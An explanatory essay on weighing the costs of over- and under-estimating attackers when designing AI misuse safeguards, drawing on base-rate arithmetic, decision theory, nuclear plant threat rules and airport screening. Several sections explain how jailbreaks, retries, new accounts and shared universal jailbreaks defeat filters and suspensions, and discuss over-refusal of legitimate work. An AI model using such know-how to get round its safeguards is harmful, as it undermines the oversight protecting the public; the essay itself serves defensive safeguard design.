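# Costs of Over- and Under-Estimating Adversarial Pressure When Designing AI Safeguards

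## What adversarial pressure is and what misjudging it costs

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using the models to do harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, they use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and can block them, and they also suspend accounts and check identities. People try to defeat all of these safeguards. A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards is usually called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in a field.

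Adversarial pressure is the number, skill, persistence and resources of the people trying to defeat a safeguard. Designers cannot observe it in advance, so every safeguard rests on a guess about it, written down or not. If the guess is too low, determined users get through. If it is too high, the safeguard blocks legitimate work, costs money and draws effort away from better protections. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of each of these harms.

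### Attackers and faults

An engineer guarding a machine against random faults can use the frequency of past failures, such as a bolt breaking once in ten thousand loadings, to estimate future ones. An attacker, however, deliberately searches for the weakest point, tries again after failing and passes on what worked. An adaptive attacker studies a safeguard's responses and changes approach until something works. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, attributes the difference between accidents and attacks to selection. Strange states of a system are hard enough to rule out when they arise by accident, and much harder when something is searching for them, because the search also reaches states the designer never imagined.

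Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker's ability to learn can change the best way to spend a defence budget. Their attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths to 200,000 for either. A defender who treats the plans as hazards with fixed probabilities, like earthquakes, puts everything into B because it is more likely to succeed. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and turns to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Defending B alone now saves 540,000 lives in expectation, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. If the attacker's research reveals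 little, concentrating on B is still the better choice. Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who reads the defender's published ranking of likely attacks and avoids the ones at the top, which makes the ranking wrong.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) gives a general version of the result for a defender with several sites. The best policy is to concentrate resources where they have the highest impact when the threat is chance, but to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is an adversary. For an AI model, the most vulnerable site is the kind of request its classifier classifies least accurately, even if ordinary users almost never send it.

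*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that two billion internet users cannot each have a fully motivated attacker, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. The traditional picture of computer security assumes that the defender must block every possible attack because the attacker will keep trying until one works. That assumption also makes design impossible. If blocking everything is necessary, a measure that blocks most attacks is worthless, and nobody can say which of two gaps to close first. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a technical report from Microsoft, explains why most users come to no harm in a given year. Someone who attacks many users has to make a profit on average. The name of a user's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

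A person who wants to cause mass casualties doesn't need to make a profit, but is still limited by time, money and patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might give for the safety of its model, and assumes the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safeguard that would stop this person might do nothing against a well-funded laboratory, so designers have to specify how much adversarial pressure a safeguard is meant to withstand.

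### Two targets, two errors

An average-case target is a design goal for ordinary use, such as the share of typical requests handled correctly. A worst-case target is a design goal for the strongest attacker the designer has decided to withstand. Even a worst-case target has a limit, and somebody has to choose it. Nuclear regulators record this choice in a design basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a facility must be able to withstand.

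Any safeguard can make two kinds of error. A wrongful block, or false positive, stops a legitimate request. A miss, or false negative, lets a harmful request through. Avoiding both errors at once is hard, although avoiding only one is easy. According to UT Austin's lecture notes *Intrusion Detection*, a system can eliminate misses by flagging everything or wrongful blocks by flagging nothing.

Assuming too little pressure leads to misses, and how much a miss matters depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the tools they already have. If a library book would have served equally well, the miss matters little. Underestimation also produces false confidence. Schneier begins *The Psychology of Security* by remarking that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that the two are not the same. A developer who wrongly believes that a filter works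 may put a more capable model behind it or spend less on watching for abuse, so one bad estimate can also lead to bad decisions about things other than the filter.

Assuming too much pressure leads to wrongful blocks, a pattern called over-refusal when there are enough of them to make a model less useful. These blocks fall mostly on people in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge or work serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner, for example, may send identical questions. Some blocked users will move to other tools, possibly ones with weaker safeguards, and the developer then loses the customer and can no longer see what they ask. Spending money and staff time on unlikely attackers also leaves less for likely ones. At the extreme, the result is security theater, meaning measures that appear protective but have little effect on real attackers.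 Airport screening is the familiar example. Frequent false alarms can also lead operators to disable or ignore a detection system, according to the UT Austin notes. Clymer and colleagues similarly worry that safety evaluations risk "crying wolf" if they are too conservative.

### What a block costs and what it saves

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Each day, it stops 95 malicious requests and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 526 for every malicious request stopped. Blocking is worthwhile only if preventing one harm outweighs the harm of about 526 wrongful blocks.

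The general rule needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that a flagged request is malicious, H the expected harm that blocking a malicious request prevents, and B the cost of one wrongful block. Blocking a flagged request prevents H with probability p and costs B with probability 1 − p, so the developer should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

In the example p is 95 divided by about 50,095, or 0.19%, and (1 − p)/p is the 526 again. Most of the trouble comes from the rarity of malicious requests, and very little from the 95%. A dataset paper on fraudulent websites, *PhreshPhish* (2025), gives the formula that connects them. If R is the share of malicious requests caught, F the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged, and r the share of all requests that are malicious, then

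p = R × r / (R × r + F × (1 − r)).

The filter's design determines R and F but not r, and p falls as r falls. With r at one in 100,000, a perfect catch rate would raise p only from 0.19% to 0.20%. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the example filter would have to cut its wrongful blocks from 50,000 a day to 95.

People find this result hard to believe. Ignoring r is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999) had already concluded, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer intrusions, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

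Filters for AI systems show the same collapse. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, which means planting commands in material an AI system reads. When one request in ten was an injection, 89% of the flags from the best detector in the paper's base-rate table were correct. That share fell to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a good headline score that gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The lowest attack rates in both papers are far above the example's one in 100,000, so a deployed filter facing rarer abuse could do much worse.

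A filter's measured error rates depend on how its decisions are counted. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports two sets of rates for the same run of the same filter. Under one counting convention, the filter has a false-positive rate of 11.70% and catches 94.77% of attacks. Under another, it has a false-positive rate of 1.51% and catches 0.80%. A developer who combines the low false-positive rate with the high catch rate credits the filter with performance it achieves under neither convention. The paper's remedy is to publish the share of requests that the system refers onward alongside the errors in its outright denials.

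Solving the inequality for p shows that the developer should block a request when p is greater than B/(B + H). If a prevented harm is worth 10,000 wrongful blocks, this threshold is about 0.01%, so the developer should block even some requests that are almost certainly harmless. The same reasoning supports a safety margin, which is the set of requests a classifier is deliberately set to block even though they are judged probably harmless. A safety margin can be rational, but only if someone has an estimate of H.

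That estimate has to include the chance that one answer actually leads to harm. Suppose, again for illustration, that a wrongful block costs a dollar, and that one malicious answer adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing a billion dollars. Then H is $1,000 and the example filter is worth having. A broader filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones would make four more catches a day but about 450,000 more wrongful blocks, or some 112,500 for each extra catch. At an H of $1,000, that change costs far more than it saves, but it would be worthwhile if the disaster cost a trillion dollars, which would raise H to $1 million. The broader filter's overall average of about 5,050 wrongful blocks per catch understates the number for each extra catch by a factor of more than twenty.

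A developer can also change the terms of the inequality. A fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, lowers B. Verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose have been checked, changes p, because a question about toxins is less likely to be malicious when it comes from a known hospital.

### Retries

So far we have treated each request separately, but an attacker can keep retrying. Suppose one person tries the same harmful question 20 times against the original filter. If the tries are independent, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A filter that looks strong by an average-case target can therefore fail more often than not against someone who spends an afternoon retrying.

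The developer can respond by switching to the broader filter, or by keeping the original one and suspending any account after three flags. The broader filter lowers the attacker's chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Suspension lowers it slightly further, to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, because the attacker has to get an answer before the third flag.

| Safeguard (illustrative) | Attacker with 20 tries gets an answer | Harmless user who sends 200 requests |
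|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 64% | 1 wrongful block on average |
| Broader filter | 18% | 10 wrongful blocks on average |
| Original filter, suspension after three flags | 14% | 8% chance of suspension |

On these numbers suspension looks like the better choice, but it also removes 8% of harmless users. Over ten days the example service receives 100 million requests, which could come from half a million harmless users sending 200 each and 50 attackers making 20 tries each. The rule suspends practically all of the attackers and about 40,000 harmless people, or 800 for each attacker. Adding suspension to the broader filter would be absurd, because 99.8% of the harmless users would lose their accounts.

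The number of harmless users suspended depends heavily on how long flags count. If the tally resets after every 20 requests, a harmless user's chance of suspension over 200 requests drops from 8% to about 0.13%, and harmless suspensions per attacker fall from 800 to around 13. Such a rule will slow a patient attacker but not stop one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same difficulty in corporate networks, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting time as a compromise.

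The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that tries are independent. A shared jailbreak works for everyone who has it, so each user gets through on the first try, however well the filter blocks other wordings, and never collects the three flags. In the terms of *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, this is a scalable attack, one whose cost grows much more slowly than the number of uses. Its weakness is that anything broadcast widely enough to reach many attackers tends to reach the defender too.

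A suspended user can also open a new account. Seven accounts with three tries each bring the attacker's chance of success back to 66%, so the value of suspension depends largely on how hard it is to get a new account. Harmless users also break the independence assumption. A toxicologist's questions resemble one another, so her wrongful flags arrive in clusters, and suspensions would fall almost entirely on a few professions.

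Clymer and colleagues deal with these problems by measuring a safeguard in attacker time instead of catch rates. They use red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard so that it can be improved. Each tester works through a set of harmful requests, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Because constant bans would disrupt the exercise, testers keep their accounts and take a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. A model then combines the curves with estimates of how many people attempt the harm, how long they are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. A safeguard lowers the risk by making success take longer than most attackers are willing to spend.

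This suits harms that need many answers. With the illustrative filter, a project that needs ten answers would trigger 190 flags on average, or about 63 account suspensions, and most amateurs would presumably give up. For a universal jailbreak, the paper simulates all safeguards failing suddenly. Under its example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit because novices need a long time to turn answers into harm. A developer who can react within one month therefore stays below the limit. The settings are invented, the paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, and the argument does not cover harms that take only a few days. Still, it accounts for how fast the developer can respond once a safeguard has failed, which the catch rate leaves out.

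### Choosing before the attackers are known

Suppose a developer must pick a safeguard without knowing whether attackers will be weak or strong. With a light safeguard, the loss is 1 (in arbitrary units) if attackers are weak and 100 if they are strong. With a heavy safeguard, the loss is 20 if attackers are weak, nearly all of it from blocked legitimate work, and 30 if they are strong.

| Safeguard (illustrative) | Weak attackers | Strong attackers | Worst-case loss | Greatest regret |
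|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Heavy | 20 | 30 | 30 | 19 |

Three common criteria for choosing a safeguard are expected loss, worst-case loss and regret. Expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. If q is the probability of strong attackers, the light safeguard has an expected loss of 1 + 99q and the heavy one 20 + 10q, so the heavy safeguard has the lower expected loss when q exceeds 19/89, or about 21%. Worst-case loss ignores probabilities and compares the largest loss under each safeguard. This favours the heavy safeguard, whose largest loss is 30, over the light one, whose largest loss is 100. Regret is the loss from the chosen safeguard minus the loss from the best safeguard against the attackers who actually came. A heavy safeguard against weak attackers has a regret of 20 − 1 = 19, and a light one against strong attackers has a regret of 100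 − 30 = 70.

The regret is 19 for overestimating adversarial pressure and 70 for underestimating it, which puts the dividing line at 19/(19 + 70), or 21%. The formula has the same form as the threshold for blocking a single request. If blocking work were twice as bad as the developer thought, the regret for overestimating would be 38 and the line would move to 35%.

Evidence about attackers matters to this choice only if it moves the estimate of q across the line. A study that raises the estimate from 30% to 60% changes nothing here, even if it is excellent research, while one that lowers it from 30% to 10% reverses the decision. Brown and Cox make the same point more generally, arguing that information that cannot change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate. Misjudging which side of the line q falls on raises the expected loss. If the true probability is 5%,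 a developer who builds the heavy safeguard has an expected loss of 20.5, compared with 6 for the light one. If it is 50%, a developer who builds the light safeguard has an expected loss of 50.5, compared with 25 for the heavy one.

The worst-case rule and the regret rule agree on these losses, but they would disagree if the heavy safeguard blocked so much legitimate work that it lost 90 against weak attackers and 95 against strong ones. The worst-case rule would still select it, because its worst loss of 95 is less than the light safeguard's 100. The regret rule would select the light safeguard, whose greatest regret is 5, compared with 89 for the heavy one. The heavy safeguard would have the lower expected loss only if the probability of strong attackers were above about 95%. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, complains that such reasoning is "only half of the cost-benefit equation",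 and the complaint applies exactly here because the worst-case rule accepts 89 units of needless loss to avoid 5.

### The case for worst-case design, and its limit

Defenders of worst-case design can reply that the comparison requires a value of q that nobody knows. Terrorism risk analysts have disputed the same issue. *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) recommended expected consequences as a first indicator of risk, although a National Research Council committee had argued that assigning probabilities to adaptive attackers was problematic. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that attackers often know things defenders do not, and that a defender cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on this missing knowledge. It proposed instead that defenders identify the range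 of probabilities consistent with what they do know, and choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that range.

This rule gives an answer between those of the other rules. If the developer knows only that q lies between 5% and 25%, the midpoint of 15% favours the light safeguard, with an expected loss of about 16 against 21.5 for the heavy one. At 25%, the expected loss is 25.75 for the light safeguard and 22.5 for the heavy one, so a cautious developer builds the heavy one. If evidence narrows the range to between 5% and 15%, the same developer builds the light safeguard, whereas pure worst-case reasoning would not respond to that evidence.

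The Alignment Forum post *worst case thinking in ai alignment* adds two reasons for pessimism that don't depend on probabilities. First, something optimising against a system will look for disastrous actions, so it isn't reassuring that they are only a small share of the possible ones. Second, cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually untrue, because a method that survives the assumption also works in every milder case. This argument is strong when a solution exists and has few drawbacks, as with encryption, which doesn't stop legitimate users from reading their own mail. But a classifier that no attacker could get past would have to block a great many legitimate users. Readers who commented on the post objected that worst-case assumptions in machine learning usually make a problem impossible, and one suggested aiming for low regret in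 the worst case instead.

An unbounded worst case rules out every release. Suppose the table had a third column for an attacker whom no safeguard stops, with a loss of 10,000 under either safeguard, and a third option of withholding the model, which loses 60 in benefits whoever the attackers are. The worst-case rule now favors withholding, and would do so for any safeguard that anyone could build and any loss from withholding below 10,000. Schneier calls this a flaw of logic because the person proposing an action has to prove the nightmare impossible. Minimizing the largest regret also favors withholding, because releasing the model carries a regret of 9,940.

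Counting only uplift, the risk that the model adds, does help. An attacker with unlimited skill and money could probably do the harm without the model, in which case the 10,000 also belongs in the row for withholding and drops out of the comparison. Clymer and colleagues make this correction by subtracting the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the AI system. The attackers who remain are those who need the model to do the harm, and a designer can specify budgets and deadlines for many of them. The subtraction removes strong attackers only to the extent that they gain nothing from the model. If the model also speeds up experts, they stay in the table, and the designer has to say how strong an expert the safeguard is meant to stop.

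Once written down, such a description tends to grow. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows why. A successful attack proves a system insecure, but no length of time without one proves it secure, so new information can justify adding a protective measure but never removing one. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because the break-in might come tomorrow. The proof does not cover predictions with a time limit. If a team defends a filter by predicting that red-teamers would defeat the system within a month of the filter's removal, that prediction can turn out false.

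## Nuclear plants and airports: security rules built around an assumed attacker

Since the late 1970s, owners of American nuclear power plants have had to plan against an attacker whom the government describes in writing. After September 11, 2001, Congress quickly imposed stricter assumptions on airports, ordering the screening of every checked bag and putting federal employees in charge of passenger checkpoints. The nuclear case is a well-documented example of how officials choose which attacker to plan for, and the airport case shows how precautions can burden people who mean no harm.

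### The attacker in the regulations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, publishes a general version of its design basis threat and sends plant owners a confidential one with the details. The public version, *Purpose and scope* (title 10, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations), describes well-trained attackers with military skills who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment they need to reach. They may come as one group or several, carrying automatic weapons and explosives, and someone who works at the plant may pass them information or fight alongside them. The regulation also lists cyber attacks and vehicle bombs arriving by land or water. Owners have to defend against all of this "with high assurance" (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007).

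The NRC leaves the number of attackers and the size of the bombs out of the public text because these details could help someone plan an attack, but outsiders therefore can't judge whether the assumed attacker is strong enough. The main public account of how the NRC decides what attacker to assume is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

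Nuclear plants leave defense against some attackers to the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (section 50.13, 1967) exempts plants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". Officials told GAO that the original worry was a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. When the NRC revised the assumed threat in 2003, it did not interpret "or other person" as excusing plants from defending against al-Qaeda, though a broad reading might have. GAO later reported that the NRC clarified in 2007 that the exemption concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

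Attacks from the air are also outside the design basis threat, because the NRC considers stopping them mainly the federal government's job, but plants still have to prepare for the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes a 2009 rule that requires fire mitigation strategies and procedures for specific aircraft threats. A plant can therefore plan for an attacker it can't stop.

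### Choosing the 2003 attacker

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the assumed threat after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. It made a larger revision in April 2003. Its threat analysts looked at which groups had used a given weapon, how often, in what kind of country, and how well guarded the targets were. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a higher number partly because a larger cell would be more likely to be caught before it acted. They had limited evidence, because most terrorist attacks had happened abroad and there was very little intelligence about nuclear plants.

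In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents plant owners, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size, and some sites lacked the land for barriers | Cut to the size the industry proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
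| Certain weapons | One would cost $1–7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Dropped several and kept others | Dropped two more |
| Insider who joins the attack | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood by vetting and monitoring employees |

The industry's estimate for that one weapon comes to an initial $65 million to $455 million across all 65 sites. Plant owners reported spending about $1.2 billion in total on security improvements since September 2001, so the objection was not trivial, although the estimate came from the people who would have to pay.

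GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, but objected that the same analysts had been reading intelligence and hearing from the industry at the same time, and had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. This made it appear that the threat reflected what plants could afford to defend against. NRC officials answered that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites, had used similar intelligence and reached a similar basis for the number of attackers, but its list included weapons that the NRC left out. That makes intelligence alone a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't prove that the industry's costs decided the matter, because two groups of analysts can read thin evidence differently.

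The decision should take cost into account, because ignoring it would mean using the worst-case rule, with all of that rule's defects. But the cost of a defence has no bearing on whether terrorists own a particular weapon, and mixing the two questions makes the answer hard to revise. If the NRC left a weapon off the list because attackers rarely use it, it should reconsider when they start using it more, whereas if it did so because the defence costs $7 million per site, it should reconsider when the defence gets cheaper. Someone who has only the final list can't tell which change to watch for.

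The commissioners' own votes had this problem. The document summarizing their changes gave no reason for removing the last two weapons. In written comments, one commissioner called these weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, and another asked whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third wanted to keep both and told GAO that he thought defending against one of them was affordable. GAO recommended that the NRC write down which factors count and how it weighs them, and have an office other than the threat analysts' collect the industry's comments.

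Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, replied in February 2006 that the commission "rejects any implication of arbitrariness". He wrote that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgment and that the voting record already explained its decisions. He also said the agency had deliberately consulted the industry early to strengthen security faster after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to finishing its proposals before consulting the industry. His explanation of the timing is fair, but his argument about the criteria is weaker, because GAO found in the voting record that commissioners had used different criteria.

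GAO eventually marked its recommendations as implemented. The NRC moved the first evaluation of outside comments to a different branch. GAO's entry on criteria cites the 2007 rule and its narrower reading of "enemy" but does not mention a list of factors or weights.

### Testing plants against the assumed attacker

The NRC tests plants with mock attacks called force-on-force inspections. A professional team tries to reach the equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material, typically in three exercises over three days. Laser gear records who has been hit. The team must stay within the numbers, weapons and tactics of the design basis threat. Under a program that began in late 2004, each site is inspected this way every three years instead of every eight.

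GAO staff watched one plant do badly in security exercises. Its barriers and guard posts looked impressive, but some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in every exercise, and they may have reached their targets in two. In two exercises, guards left their outer posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat included, so any further attacker would have found those posts empty. The guards had treated a planning assumption as a fact about how many attackers would come, a mistake that would probably not have been found by checking the equipment alone. The owner spent another $37 million on security in the following six months, and the NRC judged the plant's defence adequate on its return visit.

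The tests had flaws, most of which favored the defenders. Plants knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and in the exercises GAO observed, the attack usually began soon after the agreed start time. Before one exercise, an employee's gestures may have shown the guards where the attackers would go. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so at a plant with strong outer defenses, the inner ones might never be tested.

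A mock attack based on the design basis threat, however well run, tests a plant only against the assumed attacker. The plant can pass every time even if the assumption is wrong. The NRC partly addressed this by approving an optional exercise with stronger attackers for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises. But the plants with the most reason to avoid the exercise could decline it, so it would reveal the least about them.

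Plant owners will soon have more control over the tests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted on April 3, 2026 to cut the resources used for security inspections by about half. Owners will contribute more to the attack scenarios, which the NRC will still review and approve. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will stop leading exercises by 2028 and will instead observe exercises run by the owners. An owner who has to pay to fix every weakness an exercise finds has a reason to prefer an easy one, so the difficulty of the exercises will depend heavily on how demanding the NRC is when it approves scenarios.

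In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also proposed to loosen its security rules. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, although some of the changes it counts, such as those to drug testing, are unrelated to attackers. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflect the threats of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money.

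The proposal's executive summary puts a dollar value on the savings but not on any change in the chance of a successful attack. Herley's argument suggests that security requirements will keep growing, but budget pressure can evidently reduce them. Cuts made to save money are no better matched to the attackers than increases made out of fear.

### What bag screening cost passengers

Before September 2001, US airports screened about 5% of checked bags. By January 1, 2003, machines were screening more than 90%. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, estimated how many passengers the added screening drove away, using a sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003.

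Their method relies on airports having started screening bags at different times. New York's JFK began in late October 2002, for example, and Atlanta only around the end of the year. They estimate the effect by subtracting the change in passenger numbers at Atlanta from the change at JFK over the same period, then averaging over many such comparisons. Construction work or a local slump at JFK could produce the same difference, so as a check they also looked at passengers who were only changing planes at an airport and did not go through security there.

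Bag screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6% overall and about 9% at the fifty busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles, where driving is easiest, the drop at those airports was about 16%. No significant effect was found on connecting passengers, fares or the number of flights. The federal takeover of passenger checkpoints also had little effect on demand.

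The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11% around the estimated 6% drop. The check on connecting passengers is also imprecise and can't rule out a drop of about 4% among them. The paper has no measurements of how much time screening added. It calculates that an extra half hour would raise the full cost of a typical trip by 3.8% and cut demand by about 6%, which matches its estimate, but an extra 15 minutes would explain only half the drop.

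A simulation supports the idea that waiting drives people away. In *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time*, airlines have 32% of the market on the routes studied when inspection takes about two hours, and 49% when it takes ten minutes. Their share is not much higher at ten minutes than at twenty, so speeding up inspection beyond that point may not be worth much.

Blalock and colleagues then estimated how many people died because they drove instead of flying. A 6.3% drop in the last quarter of 2002 meant 3.2 million fewer trips, each involving 2.7 flights on average. The authors' earlier work had found about 15 additional road deaths for every million fewer boardings, so the estimate is

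3.2 × 2.7 × 15 ≈ 129 deaths.

They describe this as a very rough approximation. Even if the figure of 15 were exact, the uncertainty about passenger numbers would allow anything from about 30 to 230 deaths. The calculation also applies the full effect of screening to the whole quarter, but the study's own table lists 33 of the fifty busiest airports as starting on January 1, 2003, after the quarter had ended. The figure of 129 is therefore better understood as the possible death toll of one quarter with screening at every airport than as a count of people who died in late 2002.

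By this rough estimate, if the effect lasted a full year, it would cause about 516 road deaths. Screening would then have to prevent the loss of three or four airliners carrying 150 people each to prevent more deaths than it caused. At the low end of the range, one airliner would be enough. The authors expected the effect to fade as airports became more efficient, but they could not tell from their data how long it lasted.

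Much of the cost came from how airports did the screening. The large explosive-detection machines gave false alarms on almost 30% of bags, and at most airports passengers had to carry their luggage to a separate screening area or wait for it to be screened before check-in. Seven airports instead screened bags out of sight after passengers checked them at the counter, which guarded against the same bomber but took no extra time from passengers. The study assumed, but did not measure, that this arrangement had no effect on demand, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

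### Is it security theater?

Schneier calls airport screening security theater, meaning that it reassures the public but does little to stop attackers.

The best-known evidence for the second claim comes from covert tests. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoint screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators were trying to get through and knew a good deal about airport security, so their attempts were not a random sample (if they had been, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 1% and 12%). The result measures how checkpoints perform against a skilled attacker. The same checkpoints find thousands of guns a year in carry-on bags, many belonging to passengers who say they forgot about them. A checkpoint can therefore do reasonably well in the average case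 and still fail almost completely in the worst case.

It is harder to show that screening reassured travelers. Fewer people flew when bags were screened, so any comfort the screening gave mattered less to them than the inconvenience. Federal checkpoints left passenger numbers about the same, which could mean that comfort and inconvenience canceled out or that people hardly noticed the change. In a 2004 poll, 59% of respondents said they felt safer with federal screeners, but a government employees' union published the poll.

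The road deaths and the failed tests don't together show that airport security killed people for nothing, because passengers stayed away due to checked-bag screening, while the covert tests were of checkpoints. Neither finding shows how many attackers were deterred because they expected to be caught. A checkpoint can deter people who overestimate it, at least until its failure rate becomes public. The tests do support Schneier's criticism of checkpoints as they worked in 2015, provided that the attacker is trained, but they don't show whether screening checked bags was worthwhile.

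### The cockpit door

Schneier has usually exempted reinforced cockpit doors from this criticism. *Safer Skies* (2008), an article from INFORMS, a society of operations researchers, lists the doors among the changes meant to prevent another September 11. The doors barely delay passengers, and they don't depend on a tired screener noticing something. The assumed attacker is a hijacker in the cabin, so the pilots have to be able to keep the door closed against anyone outside.

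On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to get back in but could not, because the door was designed to resist forced entry.

Nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented, so the crash doesn't show that they were a mistake. It does show that the harm from a safeguard includes any help it gives attackers other than the one it was built to stop. The nuclear regulation is better on this point because it explicitly covers insiders, although plants rely heavily on background checks and psychological evaluations to deal with them. European regulators responded to the crash by recommending that two people be in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already required, but relaxed the advice the following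 year.

Verified access to an AI model could fail in a similar way. Looser safeguards for a hospital's toxicologists also help a toxicologist who means harm, or anyone who steals a toxicologist's account. The provider still needs to monitor how an account is used after verifying its owner's identity.

### From plants and airports to AI models

AI rules and company policies have also begun to specify the attackers a safeguard must withstand. The nuclear record suggests that the people who estimate what attackers can do should finish before they learn what the defences would cost. It also suggests that a developer should record separately which attackers it left out as unlikely and which as too expensive to stop. The guards who abandoned their posts are a reason for red-teamers to test safeguards against attackers somewhat more capable than the assumed one, to find out whether a safeguard weakens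 gradually or fails suddenly beyond that level.

However, the number of attackers is much less informative for a public model than for a plant. Attackers have to get past a plant's fence in person, in small numbers and at the risk of their lives, and breaking into one plant does not give them access to the other 64. Suppose 1,000 people attack a model and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, one of them succeeds on average. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and if that person publishes the jailbreak, all 1,000 can use it. The expected number of successful attackers then rises from 1 to about 632. A written description of the assumed attackers for an AI model therefore has to specify how much time and how many accounts they have, and whether they share what they find.

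Safeguards are easier to repair on an AI model than at a nuclear plant. A developer that learns of a bypass can change every copy it hosts at once, while the plant that failed its inspection needed six months and $37 million. A public model is more like an airport in the burden its safeguards place on legitimate users, and blocked users who move to a less protected model are like the passengers who drove instead of flying.

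Nuclear plants need mock attacks because real ones almost never happen, and the NRC's analysts had to guess what an attacker would be like from bombings and sieges in other countries. By contrast, people try to misuse popular AI models every day. A developer that records those attempts can check its written description of the assumed attacker against them and correct it within weeks, although the record will lack any attempts the developer fails to detect.

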